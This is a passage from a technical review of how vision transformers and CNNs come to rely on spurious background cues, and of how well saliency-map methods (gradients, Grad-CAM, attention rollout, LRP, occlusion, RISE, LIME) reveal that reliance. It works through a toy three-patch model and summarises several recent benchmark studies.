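| Dataset | Locality fell first, ViT-B/16 | Lock-in, ViT-B/16 | Median onset, ViT-B/16 | Median onset, ResNet-50 |
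|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.5% | 93.1% | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| UrbanCars | 82.9% | 89.4% | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Spawrious | 81.6% | 88.9% | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| ImageNet-9 | 80.3% | 87.1% | 0.63 | 0.67 |

The onset is a fraction of the network's depth, so 0.57 corresponds to about layer 7 of 12. The middle half of the Waterbirds pairs had onsets between 0.50 and 0.65, or roughly layers 6 to 8. So for a typical picture, replacing the background's tokens in the last five layers or so has little effect on the prediction.

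The high rate of lock-in in ViT-B/16 is partly a result of the experiment's design. After layer 12 the classifier reads only the class token, which the experiment never replaces, so withdrawability must end at zero. Any pair whose score is also at or below 0.20 after layers 10 and 11 counts as locked in. The onset is therefore more informative than the rate. But the class token can't fully explain lock-in, because ResNet-50 doesn't have one and 90.8% of its Waterbirds pairs still showed lock-in. ResNet-50 averages all positions just before the classifier, so replacing the background's positions could still have had an effect at the very end.

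The claim that locality falls first is weaker. Wang and Lu count locality as having fallen once it stays at or below half its starting value for two measurement points, whereas withdrawability has to drop to 0.20. This difference favours the order they found. Moving the withdrawability threshold between 0.10 and 0.30 hardly changed how often locality fell first, but they don't report a comparison in which both scores have to halve. The 88.5% also leaves out pairs in which either score never fell far enough to count.

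Locality is also an odd measure for a cue as large as a background. If the background covers 150 patches, only 46 patch tokens and the class token lie outside it. For locality to reach 0.5, those 47 tokens would have to change about three times as much, on average, as the background tokens. That is a lot for the bird's tokens, since the bird's pixels are the same in both runs. The withdrawability results don't depend on this calculation.

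Several checks support the withdrawability results. Replacing the background with another of the same type did not produce the same pattern, nor did replacing tokens at random positions outside the cue. The random-position check is of little use for large backgrounds, though, because it needs an area of equal size outside the cue. When Wang and Lu enlarged the replaced region, lock-in began later but remained common, which suggests that neighbouring positions held part of the cue. They also compared two ways of choosing the new background on 2,312 pairs. Pictures that locked in early under one method tended to do so under the other (rank correlation 0.79).

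Averaged over Waterbirds, UrbanCars and both networks, the median onset fell from 0.69 to 0.56 as the threshold rose from 0.10 to 0.30. Some pictures don't fit the pattern. In the same average, withdrawability stayed above the threshold throughout the network for 6.8% of pairs and dipped below it only briefly for another 3.3%.

Lock-in here means that by about layer 7, enough of the lake's influence has reached the class token or the bird's tokens that the lake's own tokens no longer control it. The experiment doesn't show how much of the influence is in each. The influence isn't permanent, since replacing every token, including the class token, would reproduce the second run exactly at any layer. Wang and Lu use the onset of lock-in to choose where to apply a correction called Evidence Reset, which usually works best before that point.

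### Shortcut concepts that remain traceable

*Representation Is Not Reliance* (2026), a workshop paper from the machine learning conference ICML, seems at first to find the opposite. Gröbner, Arnold and Clement trained a vision model on data with a shortcut, used automated concept discovery to find the visual patterns behind it, and followed these patterns from layer to layer. The patterns remained traceable to particular image regions through most of the network and weakened only in the final stage, where the model pools spatial detail before classification.

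Gröbner and colleagues asked whether a pattern can still be found at its place in the image, while Wang and Lu asked whether that place still controls the prediction. A pattern can still be found at its place in a layer where that place no longer controls the prediction, because attention copies information without removing the original. Locality can also fall without the cue fading from its own patches. If the differences on the lake's patches still add up to 90, but those elsewhere have grown from 10 to 135, locality drops from 0.90 to 0.40 while the lake is as easy to find as before.

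Gröbner and colleagues also weakened the patterns, which changed how much the model relied on the shortcut. They concluded that localised regions carry the shortcut. This agrees with Wang and Lu if the weakening happens before lock-in, when the cue's own patches still control most of its effect. The studies would conflict if weakening only the cue's region in a late layer removed most of its effect on the prediction. Measuring withdrawability for the concepts that Gröbner and colleagues found would show whether the studies conflict.

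Their work also distinguishes encoding a cue from relying on it. They found the same patterns, still distinct and in coherent regions, in a model trained without the shortcut. The patterns became predictive again when the researchers restored the link between cue and label in the data. Finding a shortcut concept at its original place in a late layer is therefore evidence that the model encodes the concept, but not that it relies on it.

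### Register tokens

In some models, a few background tokens lose much of the information about their own patch and hold information about the whole image instead. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) identified these tokens by their norm, the length of the token's vector. In the largest DINOv2 model, most final patch tokens had norms below 100, but 2.37% had norms above 150. These tokens began to stand out around layer 15 of 40. They appeared on patches that closely resembled their neighbours, often in plain areas of background, where losing the local detail does little harm.

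Darcet and colleagues tested what these tokens contain by training linear models to read information from a single token. The bird results come from CUB, the dataset that is the source of the birds in Waterbirds.

| Information read from one token | Ordinary patch token | High-norm patch token | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the image | 41.7% | 22.8% | – |
| ImageNet class | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
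| Bird species (CUB) | 18.6% | 84.9% | 91.3% |

The high-norm tokens were also worse for reconstructing the pixels of their own patch. A token at a patch of empty sky can thus hold little information about the sky but a lot about the species of bird in the image. The high-norm tokens' advantage in classification was small on ImageNet, but Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, measured a larger advantage on the same dataset with a different DINOv2 model. A high-norm token gave 84.5% accuracy, compared with 73.3% for a token at the centre of the image.

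Darcet and colleagues suggest that large models learn to recognise redundant patches and use their tokens as working memory. They therefore trained models with a few extra tokens, called registers, that correspond to no part of the image and are discarded at the end. In these models, the high-norm patch tokens disappeared, and classification accuracy stayed about the same or improved slightly.

Jiang and colleagues found how high-norm tokens arise in a ViT-B/16 from OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP. Fewer than ten neurons in the MLP of layer 6 were strongly active at these tokens, and the class token began attending strongly to these tokens soon afterwards. By changing where such neurons were active, the researchers could move the high norms to any patch, or arrange them in the shape of a heart. The model needed the high-norm tokens, but their position in the image didn't matter.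 Moving the high norms to an extra token outside the image left ImageNet accuracy at 71.3%, while switching the neurons off reduced it by about 20%.

Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*. They trained sparse autoencoders on tokens from layer 8 of DINOv2-small and found that the features of high-norm tokens mostly represented texture and background. Removing the five most active features from these tokens reduced the similarity between the model's original and altered representations by only 0.31%. Doing the same to the register tokens of a model trained with registers reduced the similarity by 48.17%.

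This is weak evidence against the idea of working memory, because DINOv2-small may not have high-norm outlier tokens. Darcet and colleagues found them only in the three largest of the six DINOv2 sizes they compared. Varma and colleagues took the 2.37% of tokens with the highest norms, but such a rule selects some tokens in every model, whether or not they form a separate group. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) uses a similar rule, the top 2% in each model. The large figure for registers is also hard to attribute to particular features, since removing the five least active features had almost the same effect, at 47.05%.

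Register-like (high-norm) tokens can't by themselves explain the lock-in that Wang and Lu measured on Waterbirds. If these tokens form on plain patches of background, the experiment replaces them along with the rest of the background, so any remaining influence of the lake must be in the tokens it doesn't replace. Register-like tokens could matter more when the cue is small, such as the second object in UrbanCars, because one on the road or in the sky would lie outside the replaced region and could keep information about the object.

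Adding registers doesn't restore the link between a token's position and its content either. Shi and colleagues found that registers removed the high norms from a supervised vision transformer, but the patch most similar to the class token still fell inside the object's bounding box in only 41.5% of images, compared with 42.7% without registers. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) notes that in a model with registers, the class token can take whole-image information from tokens that have no position, which makes that information harder to trace to particular patches.

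## How saliency maps for vision transformers are computed

Attention mixes information from different patches, so every saliency method needs a rule for tracing the logit back to the input patches. These rules differ enough that two methods can produce maps of the same prediction that peak on different patches.

### A toy model with three patches

Suppose a picture has three patches: a bird, a lake and some sky. For each patch, a number $x$ measures how strongly the pixels suggest "waterbird". It is 1 for the bird, 4 for the lake and 0 for the sky. The model turns each number into a token, $t = \min(x, 2)$, so the lake's token is 2 and would stay at 2 if the patch showed more water.

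In the first attention layer, the bird's token attends only to the lake. It adds the lake's 2 to its own 1 and becomes 3. The other tokens attend only to the class token, which is still zero, so they stay as they were. In the second layer, the class token gives the bird a weight of 0.6, and the lake and sky 0.2 each. The "waterbird" logit is

$$z = 0.6 \times 3 + 0.2 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 0 = 2.2.$$

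If the attention weights stay fixed, the lake contributes 1.6 of this, 0.4 directly and 1.2 through the bird's token. The bird's own pixels contribute 0.6.

### Input gradients and integrated gradients

The simplest map is the size of the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel, $|\partial z_c / \partial x|$. Using it assumes that the effect of a tiny change in a pixel measures the pixel's importance. In the toy model, the gradient is 0.6 for the bird, 0 for the lake and 0.2 for the sky. The lake's gradient is zero because there is already so much water that adding more doesn't change the score. A common variant, input × gradient, multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value. This lowers the sky to zero, and the lake stays at zero.

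Integrated gradients was designed for this problem. It starts from a baseline image $x'$, usually black, and adds up the gradients on the way to the real image:

$$M(x) = (x - x') \times \int_0^1 \frac{\partial z_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x}\, d\alpha$$

With a baseline of zeros, the lake's gradient is 0.8 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. Multiplying the average, 0.4, by the lake's value of 4 gives a score of 1.6. The bird gets 0.6 and the sky 0. These scores always add up to the difference between the logits of the image and the baseline. The main assumption is that the baseline contains no evidence, which is doubtful for a black image if the model has learned that black means night.

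SmoothGrad and VarGrad were meant to deal with noisy gradients. Both compute the gradient for $N$ copies of the image with random noise added. SmoothGrad then averages these gradients, and VarGrad takes their variance. If the noise is small, both methods would still assign zero to the lake in the toy example.

### Grad-CAM on patch tokens

Grad-CAM stops at a late layer instead of going back to the pixels. It was developed for convolutional networks, and a vision transformer's patch tokens can take the place of their feature maps. If $T_{ik}$ is the $k$-th number in the token of patch $i$, and there are $n$ patches, the map is

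$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial T_{ik}}, \qquad M_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k T_{ik}\Big),$$

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. For ViT-B/16, software usually takes the tokens at the start of the last layer. The final patch tokens wouldn't work, because the classifier reads only the class token and their gradient is zero.

The toy tokens at that point are 3, 2 and 0, and their gradients are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, which average to one third. Multiplying each token by that average gives a map of 1 for the bird, 0.67 for the lake and 0 for the sky. The bird scores highest because its token includes the copy of the lake. Grad-CAM treats a late token as if it still represented its own patch, but attention can mix in information from other patches.

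Brocki, Binda and Chung (2023), in *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers*, skip the averaging and multiply each token by its own gradient, $S_i = \sum_k T_{ik}\,\partial z_c/\partial T_{ik}$. In the toy model, this gives scores of 1.8, 0.4 and 0, which add up to the logit but attribute even more of the lake's contribution to the bird. They note that their method explains only the last layer and the classifier.

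### Attention maps and rollout

A raw attention map shows the weights that the class token gives to the patches in the last layer, averaged over heads. For the toy model these are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The sky contributes nothing but scores as high as the lake because the weights leave out what each token contains. Brocki and colleagues point out that the map also leaves out the classifier, so it is the same for every class.

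Attention rollout tries to follow the information back through all the layers. With $A_\ell$ for the attention matrix of layer $\ell$, averaged over heads, and $I$ for the identity matrix, it computes

$$R_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_\ell + I)\,R_{\ell-1}, \qquad R_0 = I,$$

and the map is the class token's row of the final $R$. The identity matrix represents the residual stream, so the formula assumes that each token keeps half of its old content and takes the other half from the tokens it attends to. It also ignores the MLPs and the contents of the tokens. In the toy model the scores are 0.15 for the bird, 0.20 for the lake and 0.05 for the sky, with the rest on the class token. The lake now comes first, but the map is still the same for every class.

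Multiplying over many layers can also shrink the scores almost to zero. Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024) found this in *SkipPLUS* for some combinations of model and method, and one rollout variant did worse than a random map on a ViT-Base. To avoid the problem, they compute a separate map from each layer in the second half of the network and add the maps together.

### Attention combined with gradients

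To make rollout depend on the class, one can multiply each attention weight by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There Is More to Attention*, do this for each head $h$ and then multiply over the layers:

$$\hat{A}_h^{(\ell)} = A_h^{(\ell)} \odot \nabla A_h^{(\ell)} + I, \qquad \hat{A}_h = \prod_\ell \hat{A}_h^{(\ell)}$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. They then keep only the unusually large values and combine the heads.

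In the toy model, the gradient of the logit with respect to a last-layer weight is the token's content, so the last layer alone gives scores of $0.6 \times 3 = 1.8$ for the bird, 0.4 for the lake and 0 for the sky. Including the first layer raises the lake's score to $1.8 \times 1.2 + 0.4 = 2.56$ and leaves the bird's at 1.8. These scores add up to far more than the logit, so only their order means much.

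Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, introduce BiCAM, which adds up layers instead of multiplying them and keeps negative scores, so the map also shows patches that count against the class. For each layer, it computes

$$\mathrm{mask}^{(\ell)} = \sum_h \big(V_h^{(\ell)} \cdot w_c^{(\ell)}\big) \odot \alpha_h^{(\ell)},$$

where $V_h$ holds the value vectors, $w_c$ is the gradient of the class score with respect to the attention output at the class token, and $\alpha_h$ is the class token's attention to the patches. It uses the last two thirds of the layers. Because BiCAM looks only at the class token's attention, it doesn't trace what the patches copied from each other. Its map of the toy prediction is 1.8, 0.4 and 0, with the bird first.

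### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the logit and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn. For a linear layer with inputs $a_j$ and weights $w_{ij}$, input $j$ receives

$$R_j = \sum_i \frac{w_{ij}a_j}{\sum_{j'} w_{ij'}a_{j'}}\, R_i,$$

which is its share of each output's relevance $R_i$. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the final scores should add up to the logit. This property is called conservation.

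In the toy model, the logit of 2.2 first splits into 1.8 for the bird's token and 0.4 for the lake's. The bird's token consists of 1 from the bird and 2 from the lake, so its 1.8 splits into 0.6 and 1.2. The final map is 0.6 for the bird, 1.6 (1.2 + 0.4) for the lake and 0 for the sky.

Attention complicates this because it multiplies weights by values, and both depend on the image. AttnLRP, a version for transformers, divides the relevance between the two and approximates the softmax by a linear function. Another version, CP-LRP, treats the weights as fixed and sends all the relevance through the values. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the total relevance survived under each rule, and found 0.29 for AttnLRP and 0.82 for CP-LRP. But because CP-LRP treats the weights as fixed, it leaves out any effect the lake has by making the model attend more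 to the bird.

HiLRP extends CP-LRP to newer transformers that merge patches or restrict attention to small windows. It needs only four kinds of rule, for linear maps, products, normalisations and rearrangements of tokens.

### Removing patches, and missingness bias

The remaining methods change the input and watch the output, so they need no access to the model's internals except when they remove tokens. Leave-one-token-out scores patch $i$ by

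$$s_i = z_c(T) - z_c(T \setminus \{t_i\}),$$

where $T$ is the full set of tokens. The Token Spuriosity Index, a measure of reliance on spurious patches, also builds on discarding tokens.

In the toy model, suppose that the bird's token attends to the empty class token when the lake is removed. The second layer then gives 0.75 of its attention to the bird and 0.25 to the sky. The logit falls to 0.75, so the lake scores 1.45. The bird scores 1.2, and the sky scores −0.55 because removing it leaves more attention for the bird and the lake.

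Occlusion paints over a patch, usually in grey or black, instead of removing it. The model still receives a token for the painted patch, and that token has its own content. Suppose the toy model gives plain grey the same token as calm water, 2. Painting the lake grey then changes nothing, so the lake scores 0 even though it contributes most to the prediction. Painting the bird or the sky grey raises the logit, so they score −0.6 and −0.4.

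| Method | Bird | Lake | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.60 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients, LRP | 0.60 | 1.60 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Attention rollout | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Attention × gradient, last layer | 1.80 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Attention × gradient, both layers | 1.80 | 2.56 | 0 |
| Removing the token | 1.20 | 1.45 | −0.55 |
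| Painting the patch grey | −0.60 | 0 | −0.40 |

Two other methods hide many patches at once. RISE applies thousands of random masks $M_i$ and averages them, weighted by the class score of the masked image:

$$M(x) = \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]} \sum_{i=1}^{N} z_c(x \odot M_i)\, M_i$$

LIME also hides random sets of patches. It then fits a linear model that predicts the logit based on which patches are visible, and uses the fitted weights as the map. It assumes that the patches' effects on the logit are roughly additive.

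In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) called the problem with painted patches "missingness bias". When they blacked out half of the patches in ImageNet photographs, a ResNet-50 predicted "maze", "crossword puzzle" or "carton" more often, because it was classifying the pattern of black squares. For the vision transformer ViT-S, they instead removed the patches' tokens after adding the position embeddings, and passed only the remaining tokens to the attention layers. The model's predictions stayed spread over the classes about as evenly as they were on the full images.

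That comparison changes both the architecture and the removal method. Jain and colleagues also blacked out patches for the same ViT-S, which caused much less bias than in the ResNet. Removing the tokens instead reduced the bias further. The transformer architecture therefore accounts for part of the reduction.

The bias can make explanations useless. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight different fill colours and found that the patches ranked most important for the ResNet agreed across colours hardly more than random patches would. They also found that hiding the top patches from the ResNet's own LIME map changed its predictions about as often as hiding the top patches from other models' maps or from a random ranking. For ViT-S with token removal, using the model's own LIME map changed its predictions clearly more often than using the other rankings.

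Vision transformers aren't immune when the fill is black. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a fine-tuned ViT correctly classified as "tumor". After they blacked out irrelevant patches, the answer changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. They measure the bias over a whole dataset as

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{masked}} \,\|\, p_{\text{clean}}\big),$$

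where each $p$ gives the share of images that the model assigns to each class, and the masks are random. It is zero if masking leaves these shares unchanged.

MCal corrects for the bias that masking introduces by training one linear layer on the model's logits, so that the prediction for a masked image matches the prediction for the original. It reportedly often reduces this bias more than retraining the whole model does. It may also hide real effects, because the layer is trained to reproduce the original prediction even when the mask covers the evidence for it, such as a tumour.

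Removing a token can also distort the score, because softmax redistributes its attention among the remaining tokens. This redistribution accounts for the toy sky's entire score of −0.55. But Jain and colleagues found that retraining ViT-S with half its tokens missing hardly changed how it responded to removal, which suggests that the original model handles missing tokens well.

### Scoring faithfulness by deletion

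The usual faithfulness test deletes patches in the order of a map's scores, highest first, and records the model's confidence after each step. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. Insertion starts with an empty image and adds the highest-scoring patches first, so a larger area is better. Su and Luo use a third version, which compares deletion in both directions:

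$$\text{Faithfulness} = \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{least important first}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{most important first}}$$

In the toy model, removing the lake's token first and then the bird's lowers the logit from 2.2 to 0.75 and then to 0. Removing the bird's token first lowers it to 1.0, and removing the lake's next lowers it to 0. Averaged over all four points, from no patches removed to all three, the logit is 0.74 when the lake is removed first and 0.80 when the bird is. A lower average is better, so the correct order, with the lake first, scores better. But the difference is small, even though the two maps would lead an auditor to opposite conclusions.

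The result also depends on how the test deletes patches. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared saliency methods on a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or without a lesion. They replaced patches with black, with white or with the darkest value in the scan, or blocked all attention to them, which removes them from the computation. These are some of the areas under the deletion curve:

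| Order of deletion | Black | Darkest value in scan | White | Attention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Attention rollout with gradients | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |

HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that multiplies tokens and gradients without averaging. When patches were blacked out, HiResCAM did slightly worse than a random order, and even the best method did barely better than random. The best methods did far better than random when attention was blocked instead.

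Poolpol and colleagues recommend blocking attention for this reason. However, their black and white fills used values outside the range of any test scan. Filling with the darkest value in the scan also separated the methods well, so the problem may be unnatural fill values rather than filling itself. The classifier was also right on only 57% of the 116 test scans, and they tested only one task.

Poolpol and colleagues also found that plain attention is at a disadvantage when the test tracks confidence in one class, because it makes the same map for all classes, whereas Grad-CAM makes a map for one class. Much of Grad-CAM's lead came from being class-specific. When they averaged its maps over the classes, its deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, which is close to random and worse than last-layer attention (0.407) and rollout (0.413).

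A bad map can score well on insertion. Mehri and colleagues, who remove tokens completely, found that even a random order does well, because a vision transformer recognises many objects from a random selection of patches. The random order did badly on deletion. Comparing scores across models is also risky, because a score can depend on the model as well as the map. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) reports that rollout on a small vision transformer had less than half the deletion area of the maps for two families of convolutional networks. Some of that gap may come from how quickly each model loses confidence when pixels are removed, regardless of the map.

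Deletion uses only the order of the patches, not the size of their scores. A good result doesn't show that the top patches contain core features, because if a model relies on the lake, the most faithful map ranks the lake first.

### What the 2026 benchmarks found

*Does Explainability Transfer?*, by Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), compared 13 saliency methods on eight models, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs with outlines of the objects. The ranking of methods on one model was only weakly related to their ranking on another, with an average rank correlation of 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

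The faithfulness test changes random sets of pixels and correlates the drop in the class score with the total saliency of those pixels. The average correlations ranged from −0.072 to 0.085 and did not differ significantly between methods (p = 0.57).

The correlations may be near zero because each trial changed only 224 features in an image of 50,176 pixels. This is a simpler explanation than the one in the HiLRP paper, which reports the same failure and attributes it to the robustness of modern transformers to masking. The ResNet-50 in *Does Explainability Transfer?* also had correlations near zero. Deletion tests, which remove far more, do show differences between methods. On ImageNet, Su and Luo measured faithfulness scores for ViT-B/16 of 0.269 for rollout, 0.340 for an LRP-based method, 0.369 for AGCAM (another method that combines attention with gradients) and 0.382 for BiCAM.

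BiCAM's lead over AGCAM comes from the test that deletes the least important patches first. When the most important patches are deleted first, AGCAM does slightly better, scoring 0.161 to BiCAM's 0.165 (lower is better). Su and Luo chose BiCAM's settings based on how well its maps cover the object. On another dataset, using all 12 layers instead of the last eight raised faithfulness from 0.463 to 0.475 but lowered overlap with the object from 0.370 to 0.284. They kept the eight layers, so the published version is not the most faithful one they tested.

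No saliency method performs best in every study. Grad-CAM was one of the two best in the breast MRI study, but it had the worst deletion score (0.414) of the seven methods that Ayyar and colleagues tested on photographs of Mexican buildings. Their own class-specific method had the best score (0.282).

The HiLRP paper compared HiLRP with 14 existing methods on ten architectures, two of them convolutional. It used the Pointing Game, which measures how often a map's highest point falls on the object. *Does Explainability Transfer?* estimates that a random point would succeed about 61% of the time on these photographs. Swin, in the table below, restricts attention to windows, and EfficientViT replaces softmax attention with a linear form that needs less computation.

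| Method | ViT-B/16 | DeiT-B | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.93 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Attention rollout | 0.64 | 0.48 | – | – |
| LIME | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| HiLRP | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues conclude that none of the earlier methods is reliable on all families of transformer. Grad-CAM does worse than chance on EfficientViT, and rollout can't run on models without a class token. LIME is a partial exception, since it scored between 0.80 and 0.94 on all ten architectures, but its maps are less stable. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, small changes to the image altered LIME's maps of ViT-B/16 about nine times as much as RISE's. HiLRP's weakest result, 0.70, was on plain ViT-B/16.

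The two papers disagree about why Grad-CAM fails on EfficientViT. The HiLRP paper attributes the failure to a missing final feature map. *Does Explainability Transfer?* found that the model does have one, a 7 by 7 grid, but that its features vary much less across positions than Swin's.

High Pointing Game scores may mean little. *Does Explainability Transfer?* also measured how much of a map's total score lies within the object's exact outline. Grad-CAM scored 56% on ViT-B/16 and no method exceeded 60% on any model, while a uniform map would score 18%. The HiLRP paper found that a fixed blob in the centre of the image, which does not depend on the model, beat every method on two other measures of overlap. When a model relies on a spurious cue outside the object, such as a lake, tests of this kind also count a map that correctly peaks on the cue as a miss.

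A map can pass the Pointing Game even when its computation has failed. When the researchers applied AttnLRP to five newer transformers without adding rules for their special layers, the scores summed to zero on four of them and to about three times the logit on the fifth. The maps still hit the object 80% to 98% of the time. HiLRP avoids both failures, but its pixel scores sum to only 13% to 77% of the logit on these models, so they don't fully account for the prediction.

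The HiLRP paper also checked saliency maps against Shapley values, which measure each image part's average effect when parts are added in many random orders. On EfficientViT-B2, the rank correlation with the Shapley values was 0.42 for HiLRP and 0.08 for Grad-CAM. On Swin, the two methods were about equal, at 0.53 and 0.52. The comparison used 50 images and did not include ViT-B/16.

### The randomisation check

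An older test checks only whether a map depends on what the model has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top down, and compared the maps before and after. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but maps from Guided Backpropagation, a popular variant of the gradient method, stayed the same no matter how much of the network was random, so they could not be explaining what the network had learned.

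*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) found a similar problem with LRP on a convolutional network. The outline of a bird remained visible in the map after several blocks of layers were randomized. A sharp outline of the object can therefore come from the image alone, though auditors tend to find it reassuring.

One weakness of the check is that its outcome depends on the images, as *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed. Guided Backpropagation passed when the images contained two objects, only one of which determined the label.

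Most published results for transformers come from people testing their own methods. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) reports that randomising the attention layers of a DeiT-small destroyed the maps. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found little similarity between maps before and after randomisation, in a transformer built to be interpretable patch by patch. The HiLRP paper says that its method also passes the randomisation test.

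Raw attention and rollout fail the first step by construction because neither uses the final classifier. Randomising that layer makes the model's predictions random but leaves both methods' maps unchanged.

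## Why a saliency map can miss the cue behind a prediction

A saliency map can pass the randomisation check, and even a deletion test, without revealing the cue behind the prediction. Some causes lie in how a method computes its scores, and a better method can remove them. Others come from the map's format, which allows only one number per patch for one image.

### Where and what

Take a picture in which a single patch shows a bird. Let $s$ measure the bird's shape and $c$ its colour, both equal to 1 here, and compare two models with the logits

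$$z_A = 2s, \qquad z_B = 2c.$$

Removing the patch lowers each model's logit from 2 to 0. Input × gradient, summed over the patch, also gives 2 for both models. The two maps are identical and both are correct. But repainting the bird so that $c$ becomes 0 leaves model A's logit at 2 and lowers model B's to 0. If colour is a spurious cue in the training data, only model B has learned a shortcut.

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, distinguish "where" in an image a network finds the features it uses from "what" those features are. In their map for a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a kind of woodpecker, the brightest area was the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe. The map did not show whether the network used the colour of these parts, their shape or both. Maps for other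 species also almost always peaked on the head or upper body.

In *Right for the Right Concept*, Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020) trained a small convolutional network on ColorMNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which each digit has its own colour in the training images but not in the test images. The network classified 100% of the training images correctly, but only 23% of the test images. It mistook a zero for a nine because the zero had the colour of the training nines. The Grad-CAM map for that prediction highlighted the digit, so an auditor who checked only that the map lay on the object would pass the network.

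A bright region can also contain two things. Singla and Feizi show a heatmap for one neuron that covers both a cougar and some wires. They could tell that the neuron responded to the wires only after altering the image to make the neuron more active.

Saliency maps don't show which feature the model used, and people tend to assume it was a part of the object. In the study *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), participants who saw saliency maps mentioned legs, tails and outlines more often than those who did not, and colour and background less often. In an experiment from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), people with saliency maps picked the more important of two concepts 52% of the time, barely better than chance.

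More accurate patch scores can't solve this problem, because the scores in the example are already right. The auditor has to change colour and shape separately, or split each patch's score into the part due to colour and the part due to shape.

### Cues that have no place

Suppose a colour tint over the whole photograph adds 4 to the "waterbird" logit, spread evenly over 196 patches. Each patch then gets $4/196 \approx 0.02$. The bird covers ten patches, and its features add another 0.3 to each, or 3 in total. The tint contributes more than the bird, but each bird patch scores 0.32 and every other patch 0.02. If the software scales the heatmap to its highest value, everything outside the bird appears at about 6% of full brightness.

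Adding up the scores inside and outside the bird helps a little. The 186 patches outside the bird total 3.8 and the ten bird patches total 3.2, so slightly more than half of the logit comes from outside the bird. This works only for methods whose scores add up to the logit, which rules out Grad-CAM and attention maps. The sum also can't show whether the model relies on a tint or on the scenery.

Methods that remove one patch at a time may miss the tint. A tint is about as easy to recognise from 195 patches as from 196, so removing any one of them may leave the logit unchanged, even though changing the tint in every patch would lower it by 4.

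Some cues, such as traces of compression or of the camera, have no single location in the image. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) suggest another, the patient's sex in chest X-rays, which may show partly through the shadow of breast tissue across much of the image. More abstract properties can also lack a single location. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) describes two sparse-autoencoder features, labelled "Despair" and "Yawning animal", that are active in several distant parts of an image.

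### When either of two cues is enough

Let $a$ and $b$ be 1 if a picture has a watermark in its left or right corner, and 0 otherwise. A model that needs only one of them might compute

$$z = 4\min(a + b,\, 1).$$

With both watermarks present, the logit is 4. Removing either one leaves it at 4, so each scores 0. The gradient is also 0 for both. But removing both lowers the logit to 0.

Defenders of saliency maps can blame this failure on removing patches one at a time. RISE, which hides random sets of patches, finds both watermarks. If it hides each patch half the time, the average logit is 4 when the left watermark is visible but 3 when an unrelated patch is visible, because both watermarks are then hidden a quarter of the time. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros also finds both watermarks and gives each a score of 2.

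Testing every set of patches takes a lot of computation. A grid of 196 patches has 19,110 pairs and over 1.2 million triples, so methods that remove patches jointly have to sample the possible sets or search through them selectively.

Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, divided each of 5,000 ImageNet photographs into 49 patches and searched for minimal sufficient sets of patches. A set is sufficient if the model keeps at least 90% of its confidence when the rest of the image is blurred, and minimal if no smaller part of the set is sufficient. They also counted the smaller subsets with which the model kept at least half of its confidence.

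| Model | Sets found per image | Patches per set | Subsets keeping half the confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| DeiT-S | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, trained to imitate a convolutional network | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |
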